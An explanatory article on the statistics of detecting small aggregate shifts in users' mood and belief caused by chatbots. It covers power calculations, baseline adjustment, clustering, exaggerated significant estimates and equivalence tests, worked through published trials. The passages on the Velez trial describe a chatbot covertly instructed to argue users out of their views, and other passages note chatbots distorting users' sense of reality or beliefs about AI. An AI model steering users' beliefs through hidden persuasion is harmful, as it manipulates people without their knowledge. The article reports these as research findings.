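# Measuring aggregate shifts in user mood and belief caused by deployed conversational AI

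## What an aggregate shift is and why it is hard to see

Chatbots are programs that reply to people in ordinary language. They include general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and companion apps, such as Replika, that people talk to as a friend or partner. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Most of them want help with a task, but many also talk about their troubles. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults recruited to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily.

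Chatbots have so many users that they could change how a population feels or what it believes even if no single user notices a change. An aggregate shift is a change in the average or spread of a population's moods or beliefs that would not have happened without the chatbot, or without a given version of it. The hard part is determining what would have happened otherwise.

Statisticians handle it with potential outcomes. For each person *i*, imagine two scores on the same scale at the same date: Yᵢ(a), the score in the world as it is, and Yᵢ(b), the score the same person would have had in some stated alternative. The effect on that person is the difference between them, and the shift in the average for a population of N people is

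Δ = (1/N) Σ [Yᵢ(a) − Yᵢ(b)].

Each person can supply at most one of the two scores, so *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) treats the task as a missing-data problem. Researchers therefore use one group as a stand-in for another. This works when the groups are exchangeable, meaning that each would have scored like the other if they had swapped conditions. Random assignment is the most reliable way to get such groups.

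The formula also requires choosing a population. Suppose 30% of a country's adults use chatbots, which lowers their loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations (SD, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average), and nobody else's loneliness changes. The shift is 0.10 SD among users and 0.03 SD among all adults, and both figures are correct.

### Three alternatives

The size of an effect is defined only relative to an alternative. In *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, Greenland (2005) gives the example of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day, which can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking and prevent it relative to smoking two packs a day. Studies of chatbots use at least three alternatives, and readers often mistake a result about one for a result about another.

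One alternative is no chatbot at all. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for fourteen days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses. If the researchers had blocked only ChatGPT, many participants could have switched to a rival, and the trial would have compared one chatbot with another. Taking a chatbot away also differs from introducing one. As Zhao and colleagues note, a trial that gives AI to newcomers can measure effects only on new adopters, while someone who has used AI for two years may have stopped asking colleagues for help long ago.

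Less use is a vaguer condition because it leaves open what reduces the use. Greenland warns against estimating the effect of removing an outcome without saying what removes it. His example is a heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. If he had never started smoking, he might have lived for decades longer, whereas if a new chemotherapy had cured the tumour, a heart attack might have killed him soon afterwards. Minutes spent with a chatbot are an outcome in this sense. A message cap, a price rise, a payment from researchers and a new friend could each halve them, and there is no reason to expect all four to have the same effect on mood. So "the effect of halving use" has no single value, and a curve of loneliness against the minutes people chose for themselves is a poor forecast of how a cap would affect loneliness.

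The remaining alternative is a different version of the chatbot. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, everyone talked to a chatbot based on an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five settings, which ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, call this kind of contrast a policy effect, where the policy is the rule that turns the conversation so far into the chatbot's next message. A company needs this contrast when deciding what to release. But the contrast cannot show whether chatbots are good or bad for people, because two versions that raised loneliness equally would show a difference of zero.

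Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll escalates it, so they have very different conversations with the same version. A well-controlled comparison of versions can show that the version affected outcomes, but researchers need further assumptions to attribute the effect to the rudeness of what people actually read.

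### How researchers score mood and belief

Momentary affect, or how a person feels right now, is the outcome that changes fastest. Kirk and colleagues had participants use an affect grid to rate how pleasant their feelings were and how aroused they felt, before and after conversations. Other studies use sliders from 0 to 100. These ratings can change within minutes because of things like a meal or a bad email.

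Loneliness is usually measured with the UCLA (University of California, Los Angeles) Loneliness Scale. Respondents rate 20 statements, such as "I have nobody to talk to", from 1 (never) to 4 (always), for a total between 20 and 80. Shorter versions save time but are somewhat less precise. *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale* reports the internal consistency of each version, which measures how well the items agree and has a maximum of 1. It was 0.89 to 0.94 for the full scale, 0.84 for the eight-item version, and 0.72 to 0.87 for the three-item version.

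Researchers usually measure general well-being with the WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire. People rate five positive statements about their past two weeks, each from 0 to 5, and researchers multiply the sum by four to get a score out of 100. Scores below 50 suggest poor mental well-being, according to *Psychometric properties of the Armenian and Georgian versions of the PHQ-9, GAD-7*. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, treats a ten-point change as the smallest that is clinically relevant.

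On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, people rate how often they had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks, for a total score of 0 to 27. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth* treats a score of 10 as the start of moderate symptoms and a five-point change as relevant. The GAD-7 covers seven anxiety symptoms in the same way. Large surveys often use a four-question combination of the two.

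A scale that covers the past two weeks responds slowly, because one conversation is a small part of what a person sums up. An effect on these scores needs weeks to show and perhaps months to reach full size. Loneliness also shifts slowly because it depends on friendships and routines, which take time to change. Retest correlations of 0.84 for the PHQ-9 and, in *Beyond contextual stressors*, 0.73 for the UCLA scale fit this pattern but are limited evidence for it. They measure whether people keep their places relative to one another, so they would not change if everyone became slightly lonelier by the same amount. Fast and slow measures can also disagree. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer versions lifted mood in the moment but made no detectable difference to emotional health over a month.

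There is no standard questionnaire for beliefs, so researchers typically write several items, have people rate them on 0–100 sliders, and average the ratings into an attitude index. People's agreement with a specific claim can change within one conversation, while their broader outlook probably takes longer to change. Only a repeat survey can show whether a change lasted or people were just being polite.

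To compare scales with such different ranges, researchers divide the change by an SD, so the result depends on which SD they use. *Just the Facts* (2026), which reports experiments using AI to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, included only people whose belief was in the upper half of the scale, which narrowed the spread of starting scores. In the standard condition of its first study, the SD was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. A ten-point fall is therefore 0.64 SD using the starting SD, 0.41 using the final SD and 0.50 using the average of the two. For a claim about a population, the natural choice is that population's SD before the change, which trials that recruit a narrow range of people do not provide.

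### Small averages and large numbers

If WHO-5 scores in a population have an SD of 20 points, a shift of 0.03 SD is 0.6 points. One person's score can only change in steps of four points, so the shift is equivalent to about one person in seven answering one of the five questions one notch differently. No user would notice it, no doctor would act on it, and a trial would need tens of thousands of participants to detect it reliably.

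If a distress score follows a normal, bell-shaped curve and everyone's score rises by 0.03 SD, the share of people more than 2 SD above the old average grows from 2.28% to 2.44%. Among the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reports, that is about 2 million more people.

The 2 million people who cross the cut-off were already within 0.03 SD of it and have changed no more than anyone else, so it would be wrong to call them new cases of illness. Whether the figure matters depends on how harm relates to the score. If the risk of, say, missing work rises gradually with distress, a tiny increase across a billion people adds up to a lot of missed work, including among people who never come near the cut-off. If harm follows only from large individual changes, the 2 million are an artefact of where the cut-off was set. The normal curve is also a simplification, since many people score at or near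 zero on a depression questionnaire.

The same average could also arise if 1% of users, otherwise typical, rose by 3 SD while the other 99% stayed the same.

| Scenario | Change in average | SD of scores | Share above 2 SD | Share above 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 1.00 | 2.28% | 0.13% |
| Everyone rises by 0.03 SD | 0.03 | 1.00 | 2.44% | 0.15% |
| 1% rise by 3 SD | 0.03 | 1.04 | 3.09% | 0.63% |

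In the concentrated case, 12 million people are severely affected, and about 10 million more than before lie beyond the 2 SD line. A company might adjust the chatbot's default tone in response to the mild general effect, but in the concentrated case it would need to find the small share of users in trouble and treat them differently. The company cannot tell from the average which situation it is in. If the other 99% had each improved by 0.03 SD, the average would not have moved, even with 12 million people in trouble.

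There is some reason to take seriously the possibility that effects are concentrated in a few users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues in conversations. This doesn't show that ChatGPT changes those users more than others. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of their participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, even though the averages for psychological health were flat. But they sorted participants into four classes by whether liking and wanting rose or fell, so chance alone would put a fair number of people in each.

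Comparing whole distributions helps, since the last two columns of the table separate the scenarios, but it does not fully solve the problem. If two randomized groups have identical distributions, the chatbot may have done nothing, or it may have made some people worse and as many others better, so that they traded places. We can't tell which happened without both potential scores for the same person.

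### What else can produce the same pattern

An effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation is smaller than many ordinary differences between people and between weeks. Four of these complications come up in nearly every study of chatbots.

Self-selection means that people who use a chatbot, or use it heavily, differed from other people beforehand. A man who installs a companion app after his wife dies would score as lonely with or without it, but his score would make the app look harmful in a survey that compares users with non-users. Selection also affects who answers surveys. Phang and colleagues offered theirs through a pop-up in ChatGPT, and caution that the users who filled it in may not resemble the rest.

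In reverse causation, mood drives use. A student who feels low one night talks to ChatGPT for two hours. The record shows a long session beside a poor mood rating, just as it would if long sessions lowered mood. Following the same student over time removes her fixed differences from other students, but it doesn't solve this problem, because her use still changes with her mood.

Common shocks are events that affect users and non-users alike, such as elections, the onset of winter or news of layoffs. Say a company releases a new version in late October and its users report more anxiety by mid-November, after an election and two weeks of shortening days. According to Greenland, the error in such a before-and-after comparison equals the change that would have happened without the release. If anxiety would have risen by 0.05 SD anyway and researchers observe a rise of 0.08 SD, the new version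 caused only 0.03 SD of it. Researchers could estimate the 0.05 SD from a group that stayed on the old version through the same weeks.

Spillover is an effect of one person's use on somebody else. Höfler gives the example of influenza, where vaccinating some people protects others. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, some participants who had given up AI asked relatives for recipes and brainstormed with colleagues instead. Those relatives and colleagues had more conversation as a result, but they were not in the trial and nobody measured their loneliness.

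Random assignment rules out self-selection, reverse causation and common shocks as explanations for a difference between groups, apart from chance imbalances. It does not address spillover, which the standard analysis assumes is absent; Fresh and Shin list "no interference" among the conditions for even the simplest estimate. This is a serious assumption when measuring an aggregate shift. A trial with a few hundred scattered volunteers shows what happens when one person stops using chatbots while everyone around them continues. If a whole town stopped, more neighbours might be glad to be asked for help, and the effect on loneliness could be larger than any such trial would find. Spillover can also change the comparison group's beliefs. If a chatbot persuades a user of some claim, and the user repeats it at dinner and convinces the non-users at the table, the measured difference between users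 and non-users shrinks while the population's total shift grows.

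## How many people a study needs

Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but in any one trial they still differ a little by chance. If researchers split 500 people at random and treat both halves identically, the average loneliness of the halves will typically differ by about 0.07 SD, more than twice the 0.03 SD shift in the earlier example. To detect a shift that small, researchers need groups large enough that the chance difference is well below 0.03 SD.

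### The two-group rule

Statisticians measure this luck with the standard error, which is roughly how much an estimate would vary from one repeat of the trial to the next. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n people each is √(2/n) SDs. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because luck alone would produce a difference that large only 5% of the time.

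Suppose the true effect is d. Estimates from repeated trials would scatter around d in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So 80% of trials will find a significant effect if d is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The 80% is the trial's power, the chance that it detects an effect of the assumed size. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes that level as standard for prospective studies in public health. Because the formula divides by d squared, detecting an effect one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

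| True effect (SD) | People per group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 174 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 780 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 12,600 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 34,900 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 314,000 |

The rule is a close approximation. For an effect of 0.2 SD, *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* (Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure, 2026) gives 394 people per group.

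The same rule can be applied to a published study by multiplying its standard error by 2.8. The result is the study's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect it had an 80% chance of finding. The chance is lower for smaller effects, falling to 29% for an effect half that size.

### What changes the number

Much of the variation in loneliness scores comes from lasting differences between people. If researchers measure everyone before the trial, they can subtract the part of each final score that the first score predicts. Technology companies call this CUPED, for "controlled experiments using pre-experiment data". A group's adjusted average is its final average minus θ times the amount by which its baseline average exceeds the overall baseline average. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) derives the best value of θ, which multiplies both the variance (the square of the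 standard error) and the required sample size by 1 − R². Here R² is the share of the outcome's variation that the baseline measures jointly predict, which for a single measure is its squared correlation with the outcome. The adjustment adds no bias, because random assignment gives both groups the same expected baseline.

Adjusting for a predictor reduces the required sample by the square of its correlation with the outcome, so weak predictors help little. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the sample, while the retest correlations quoted earlier, 0.73 for loneliness and 0.84 for the PHQ-9, would save 53% and 71%. For an effect of 0.03 SD, a correlation of 0.84 cuts the requirement from 17,400 per group to about 5,100. Analysing each person's raw change is less efficient. It multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two measurements, so it has no benefit when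 r is 0.5 and increases the variance when r is lower.

*Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) points out that many experiments have no earlier data to adjust for, or only data unrelated to the outcome. For example, someone who opens an account on the day a product launches has no history with it. The paper also warns that some outcomes are so skewed that a study would still need a very large sample even after a massive reduction in variance. Messages about suicide would be like this, since nearly everyone sends none before or during the trial.

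An unreliable scale makes an effect look smaller. Random error in the answers leaves the average difference between groups alone but widens the spread of scores, so the difference is a smaller fraction of an SD. The observed effect is the true one times the square root of the scale's reliability. With the three-item loneliness scale at its lowest reported reliability, 0.72, a true effect of 0.10 SD appears as 0.085, and the sample per group rises from 1,570 to about 2,180. Noise also weakens the correlation between baseline and outcome, so researchers who shorten a questionnaire pay for it twice. (If they planned around an effect that somebody measured with the same short scale, that figure already includes the shrinkage.)

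If assignment changes exposure for only half the people in a group, the average effect halves and the sample must quadruple. In general, the required sample size is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the share exposed. In the earlier example, where 30% of adults used chatbots, a trial that recruited only users would need 1,570 people per group to detect their 0.10 SD change in loneliness, while one that sampled all adults would need 17,400 per group. When some people in the comparison group get the treatment anyway, the relevant share is the difference in exposure between the groups.

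Finally, a study usually needs more people if it assigns them in clusters. To limit spillover, researchers may assign whole towns or circles of friends together, so that people who influence one another get the same version. According to *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026), this can substantially reduce spillover but typically increases the variance. People in one town share an economy and the weather, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand people scattered across a country. The sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people measured in each cluster and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of all variation that lies between clusters.

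Even a tiny ICC matters when clusters are large. With 1,000 people per town and an ICC of 0.01, the required sample grows by a factor of 11, and detecting 0.03 SD takes about 192 towns per group. Surveying more residents hardly helps, because with unlimited residents per town the trial would still need 174 towns per group. Better baseline data helps more. *CUPED on Steroids* (Pankratev and Arora, 2026) studies clustered experiments and "switchback" experiments, which alternate the same units between versions. It finds that baseline measures are especially valuable when they predict differences between the randomized units, but it also derives a ceiling on what any such adjustment can recover.

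### The precision of two chatbot trials

Published trial reports rarely include the smallest effect the trial could have detected, but readers can work it out from the standard error or the p-value. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some participants a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved 0.034 SD in the intended direction, with a standard error of 0.018.

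The comparison involved 1,154 people with the persuasive chatbot and 1,412 with an ordinary one. Without adjusting for baseline data, the standard error would be √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412), or about 0.040. The same formula gives 0.037 for the team's earlier pilot of 2,922 people, which matches the unadjusted figure they report. With the adjustment, the main trial's standard error was 0.018, so the baseline data cut the variance to (0.018/0.040)², or about a fifth of its unadjusted value. The researchers had six pre-treatment measures of each person's attitude to basic income, which together predict a final answer much better than one survey can.

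The minimum detectable effect was therefore about 0.05 SD, compared with 0.11 without the baseline data. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD without those data would have taken about 12,500 people instead of 2,566. Adjusting for baseline may itself have reduced the required sample by somewhat less than this, because the calculation assumes that the outcome had an SD of 1. Velez and colleagues averaged three standardized items and reversed the scores of people whom the chatbot argued against, and both steps tend to lower the SD.

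Only about half of the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot saw its arguments. Assignment raised exposure by 51 percentage points, and dividing the effect of assignment by 0.51 gives an effect of 0.068 SD on the people it exposed to the arguments. The standard error also roughly doubles, to 0.035, so the larger estimate is no stronger evidence that the effect exists.

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, assuming a fifth would drop out. Two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by only 0.099 SD, a third of the effect they had planned for, but the result was still significant (p = 0.028). If that p-value is two-sided, the estimate is 2.2 standard errors from zero, which implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.13 SD. A simple comparison of the 500 people who finished would have had a standard error of 0.089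 SD and a minimum detectable effect of 0.25 SD.

The extra precision came from using baseline scores and surveying people repeatedly. The main analysis combined five waves of surveys, although the researchers had registered a simpler comparison of baseline and final scores. Averaging several waves cancels out some of the noise in each. But the model assumed that, apart from each person's usual level of loneliness, the ups and downs in one wave were unrelated to those in the next. If people feel lonelier than usual for a fortnight at a time, neighbouring waves partly repeat each other, and the true standard error is larger than 0.045.

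How much this matters depends on how stable the scores are. With a single final score from 500 people and a retest correlation of 0.73, the standard error would be about 0.061, and the same estimate of 0.099 would have a p-value of about 0.10. Zhao and colleagues report effects of similar size and direction when they weighted the registered analysis to allow for dropout, which supports the estimate more than its precision.

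### Why significant estimates tend to be too large

With a standard error of 0.045 SD, an estimate has to reach 0.088 SD to be significant. Suppose giving up AI for two weeks lowers loneliness by 0.05 SD. A trial this precise would produce a significant result only if chance raised the estimated reduction to at least 0.088 SD, which would happen about 20% of the time. The significant estimates would average about 0.11 SD, more than twice the true effect. The published estimate of 0.099 SD is what a reader should expect if the true effect were half that size and only significant trials attracted attention. It is also quite compatible with a true effect of 0.10 SD.

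Gelman and Carlin call this exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error and define it as the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. A type S (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. At 80% power, significant estimates average only 1.12 times the true effect. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%. Jaksic and colleagues simulated trials with a true effect of 0.5 SD and found that significant estimates averaged 1.44 times the true effect at 50% power, 2.35 times at 20% and 4.74 times at 10%. The last figure is partly due to the tiny samples in those simulations. With a true effect of 0.2 SD, which takes a larger sample to reach 10% power, it was 3.64.

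Even with a sample of thousands, a statistically significant result can be misleading if the true effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin discuss a study of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference was significant, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. But other research on sex ratios has mostly found differences of around one point or less. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result from this study would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and overstate the size of the difference 25-fold on average.

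The calculation needs a plausible effect size from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. There is little outside evidence for chatbots, so a range of values reflects the uncertainty better than a single value. For example, if the true persuasion effect in the trial by Velez and colleagues were 0.02 SD, statistically significant estimates would average about 0.04 SD.

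*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these error rates help little in designing studies or interpreting results. It recommends instead reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would have been significant (0.088 here), or correcting the estimate for selection. The disagreement is partly about where the bias comes from. Estimates from small randomized trials are inflated when people pay attention only to the significant ones, not merely because the trials are small. If journals and companies published every trial, readers could average the estimates, and the high and low ones would balance out. Until they do, it is sensible to treat a barely significant estimate from a low-powered trial as probably too high.

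### Rare outcomes

Researchers can study severe harms by counting events instead of averaging scores. Anthropic reports that roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations with its chatbot Claude showed severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. The company might want to know whether a new version changes that rate by a tenth.

For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is almost exactly p when the event is rare. A relative change of r is an absolute change of p × r. Substituting these into the two-group rule gives

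n per group ≈ 15.7 / (p × r²).

With p = 1/1,300 and r = 0.1, this is about 2 million conversations per group. About 1,570 of those would be flagged, and detecting a 10% change in any outcome, however rare, takes about that many events in each group. Large changes require far fewer conversations, about 31,000 per group for a doubling of the rate.

The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but one person may have dozens, and someone who believes that his neighbours are spying on him may return to the subject every night. If users average ten conversations each and the ICC is 0.05, the clustering factor is 1.45 and the requirement rises to about 3 million. It would rise further if a few people accounted for a large share of the conversations. False alarms also increase the requirement. If half the flags are mistakes that occur equally often with both versions, a 10% change in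 real cases appears as a 5% change in flags, and the sample must be four times as large.

Even a perfect count of risky conversations would not show how many led to harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the source of the figure, mainly measured the potential for harm because chat records often do not reveal what users believed or did afterwards. If only some of the flagged conversations lead to harm, detecting a 10% change in actual harm would take an even larger sample.

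A rare outcome can still be the better one to study if the effect is concentrated in a few people. In the earlier example, 1% of users became 3 SD more distressed and nobody else changed. Detecting the 0.03 SD shift in the average takes 17,400 people per group. But the share of people more than 3 SD above the old average rises from 0.13% to 0.63%, which takes only about 2,400 per group to detect. If everyone's distress rose by 0.03 SD instead, detecting the shift in the average would still take 17,400 people per group, but detecting the change in the number of extreme scores would take over a million. Researchers who do not know which pattern to expect should register both outcomes. The advantage of counting extreme scores depends on using a questionnaire that distinguishes severe from very severe distress, and many do not.

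### When a null result is informative

A non-significant result can mean that the effect is negligible or that the study was too small or noisy to find it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "non-significant" results*, call reporting such results as "no effect" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* found that when abstracts in leading economics journals report a non-significant finding, over 72% present it as the absence of a meaningful relationship.

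An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Researchers first choose a smallest effect of interest, Δ. Then they run two one-sided tests, one against an effect of −Δ and one against +Δ:

t₁ = (estimate + Δ) / standard error

t₂ = (estimate − Δ) / standard error.

In a large sample, they can reject both if t₁ is above 1.645 and t₂ is below −1.645. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies between −Δ and +Δ.

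*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, describes a study meant to show that carrying heavy boxes tired people without changing their mood. Average positive mood was 4.55 in one group and 4.87 in the other, with 15 people in each, and the chapter treats half a point as the smallest difference that matters. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.99 to 0.35. Because it included both zero and drops of more than half a point, the result was inconclusive. With the same averages and 200 people per group, the interval would run from −0.498 to −0.142. The difference in mood would then be statistically significant, but also significantly smaller than the half point that matters.

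Both chatbot trials reported null results, but one was much more precise than the other. Two weeks after their experiment ended, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in emotional state (0.076 SD, p = 0.294). The implied standard error is 0.072 and the 90% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.20, so an effect twice as large as the one they found on loneliness could have gone undetected. Velez and colleagues found no significant effect on attitudes in any of seven weekly surveys, with standard errors of at most 0.020 and every weekly interval between −0.06 and 0.06 SD. That null result is informative for anyone who regards 0.1 SD as the smallest shift worth acting on, but not for someone worried about a shift of 0.03 SD.

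Equivalence tests need large samples too. If the true effect is exactly zero, a test needs about 17.1/Δ² people per group for 80% power, or about 19,000 for a Δ of 0.03. If the true effect is 0.015, half of Δ, the number rises to about 55,000.

Choosing Δ is the hard part. One approach is to find the smallest change that people notice. In *Validity of the Anchor in Estimating the Smallest Subjectively Experienced Difference* (Anvari, 2023), 903 people rated their mood from 1 to 5 on two consecutive days, then said whether they felt different. On average, ratings fell by about 0.55 points among people who felt "a little less positive", but rose by less than 0.2 among those who felt "a little more positive". Ratings also fell by about 0.15 among people who reported no change. Anvari warns against using these figures as thresholds in other studies.

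Such a threshold also works poorly for aggregate shifts, because it would exclude exactly the changes too small for any individual to notice. Δ has to come instead from the decision at hand, such as how much extra distress a company would accept in exchange for a more useful chatbot. People will disagree about that, and a study can help by reporting its full interval so that readers can apply their own limits.

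In very large trials, differences too small to matter can be statistically significant. With a million users in each group, the standard error is 0.0014 SD, so a difference of 0.003 SD is significant. Nearly every change to a chatbot might pass that test in one direction or the other. A minimum-effect test checks whether the effect is significantly larger than Δ rather than larger than zero, which takes more people, according to the textbook chapter. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) recommend a three-sided test, which checks whether an effect is meaningfully negative, negligible or meaningfully positive. This suits studies of mood, because a chatbot could plausibly improve or worsen it.

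### Several outcomes and preregistration

A trial that measures loneliness, anxiety, well-being and a dozen other outcomes has many chances to find an effect by luck. If a chatbot has no effect on 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level is 64%. Outcomes in real trials overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten outcomes, each must reach p < 0.005, and keeping 80% power then takes about 70% more people. Holm's method loses less power. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer test, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the expected share of false findings among the significant results. It suits researchers who are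 screening many outcomes for leads and can tolerate a few mistakes.

Each method requires a decision about which outcomes belong together. Zhao and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg within families of related outcomes, but left loneliness and emotional state uncorrected because they had registered each as a separate hypothesis with a predicted direction. That choice is defensible, but the headline result depends on it. If they had treated the two as a pair, Holm's method would have required the smaller p-value to be below 0.025, and the p-value for loneliness was 0.028.

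Preregistration means filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the results. It matters most when results are close to the threshold for significance. Velez and colleagues registered a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the direction the chatbot argued. Their result is comfortably significant on that test (p = 0.025), but the ordinary two-sided 95% interval just touches zero. If they had picked the direction after looking at the data, they would have doubled the chance of a false positive. They filed the plan after assigning participants but before collecting any outcome data, so readers know they didn't choose the direction to fit the results.

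A registered plan is useful even when researchers depart from it, because readers can check the changes against the original. Velez and colleagues list six deviations from theirs. They dropped a second survey, planned for four weeks later, because the first effect was so small, so it is unknown whether that effect lasted. They also compared the weekly results with a larger control group than they had registered, and they report both comparisons. For an effect of a few hundredths of an SD, the plan should specify the main outcome, the baseline measures used for adjustment and the smallest effect of interest, since changing any of them could reverse the conclusion.

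## Experiments that assign or withhold chatbot use

The most direct way to learn how chatbots affect people is to randomly assign who uses them. Some researchers ask people to start daily conversations with a chatbot, and others pay regular users to stop. The meaning of the results depends on what the comparison group does in the meantime, and in two well-known trials that group was also talking to a chatbot.

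### Trials in which everyone uses a chatbot

In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to a chatbot every day. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. But people who used the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* also describes this finding.

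The finding about heavier users is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial. The researchers randomized the mode and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and low mood may have led some to talk longer. For example, a woman whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot for an hour every night and would have finished the month lonelier even without it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for a later break-up.

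Random assignment does allow a rough test of whether extra minutes cause harm. People assigned a voice chatbot chose to spend more time on it than people assigned a text one. If the extra minutes were harmful, the voice groups should have ended up worse off, but the researchers detected no such difference. This is weak evidence because voice and text differ in other ways, and a pleasant voice could have offset the harm of longer sessions. The trial was also fairly small. With about 327 people per mode and the retest correlation for loneliness quoted earlier, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.15 SD or more, and the effect of the extra minutes could easily be smaller.

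Since every group used a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether chatbots make people more or less lonely overall. Participants were slightly less lonely on average at the end than at the start. The chatbot may have helped them, or they may have signed up at a low point and recovered on their own. The log analysis by Phang and colleagues, published alongside the trial, also lacks a comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT.

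Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial with the same limitation. Participants talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. After emotional conversations, people with a warm version felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale than people with a cold version, adjusting for how they had felt beforehand. The improvement from the warm versions shrank by about 0.12 points per session. By the end, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). This estimate is precise, but it measures only the effect of warmth, because every participant had a chatbot.

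To measure the effect of a month of conversations, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people had one session and came back a month later. Compared with this group, people who had discussed politics with the chatbot every weekday scored 0.09 SD higher on emotional health, while people who had discussed their personal lives scored about the same (a difference of 0.01 SD). (The interval printed for the 0.09 estimate, 0.08 to 0.25, is not centred on the estimate as it should be, so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint.) The researchers recruited both samples from the same pool but did not randomly assign people between the trials. People willing to commit to a month of daily sessions may be more organized, or have more free time, than people who sign up for one session.

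The comparison between topics is more trustworthy because the researchers randomized it. People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people assigned to political ones (95% interval −0.11 to −0.01). This could mean that emotional conversations with a chatbot slightly harm emotional health or that political ones slightly improve it. The one-session group's results suggest the second explanation, but that group was not randomized.

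The trial also changed what people believed about AI. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AI is actually conscious, has emotions and can feel pain. After a month, people with a warm version scored 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than people with a cold one. In the one-session trial, the difference a month later was only 0.9 points and not significant, so changing this belief seems to require repeated contact. People with warm versions were also more likely, by 5.8 points, to say they would seek AI companionship in future. A company could therefore release a version that leads people to use chatbots more for companionship, and a month of mental health questionnaires would not detect the change.

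Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the MIT and OpenAI data in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Over 28 days, participants' preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

### Trials with a comparison group that does something else

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to spend a few minutes a day on one of three activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend. Others texted with a first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The journal group is useful because putting feelings into words every day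 might help by itself. If the researchers had compared Sam only with no activity, they could have mistaken that benefit for an effect of the chatbot.

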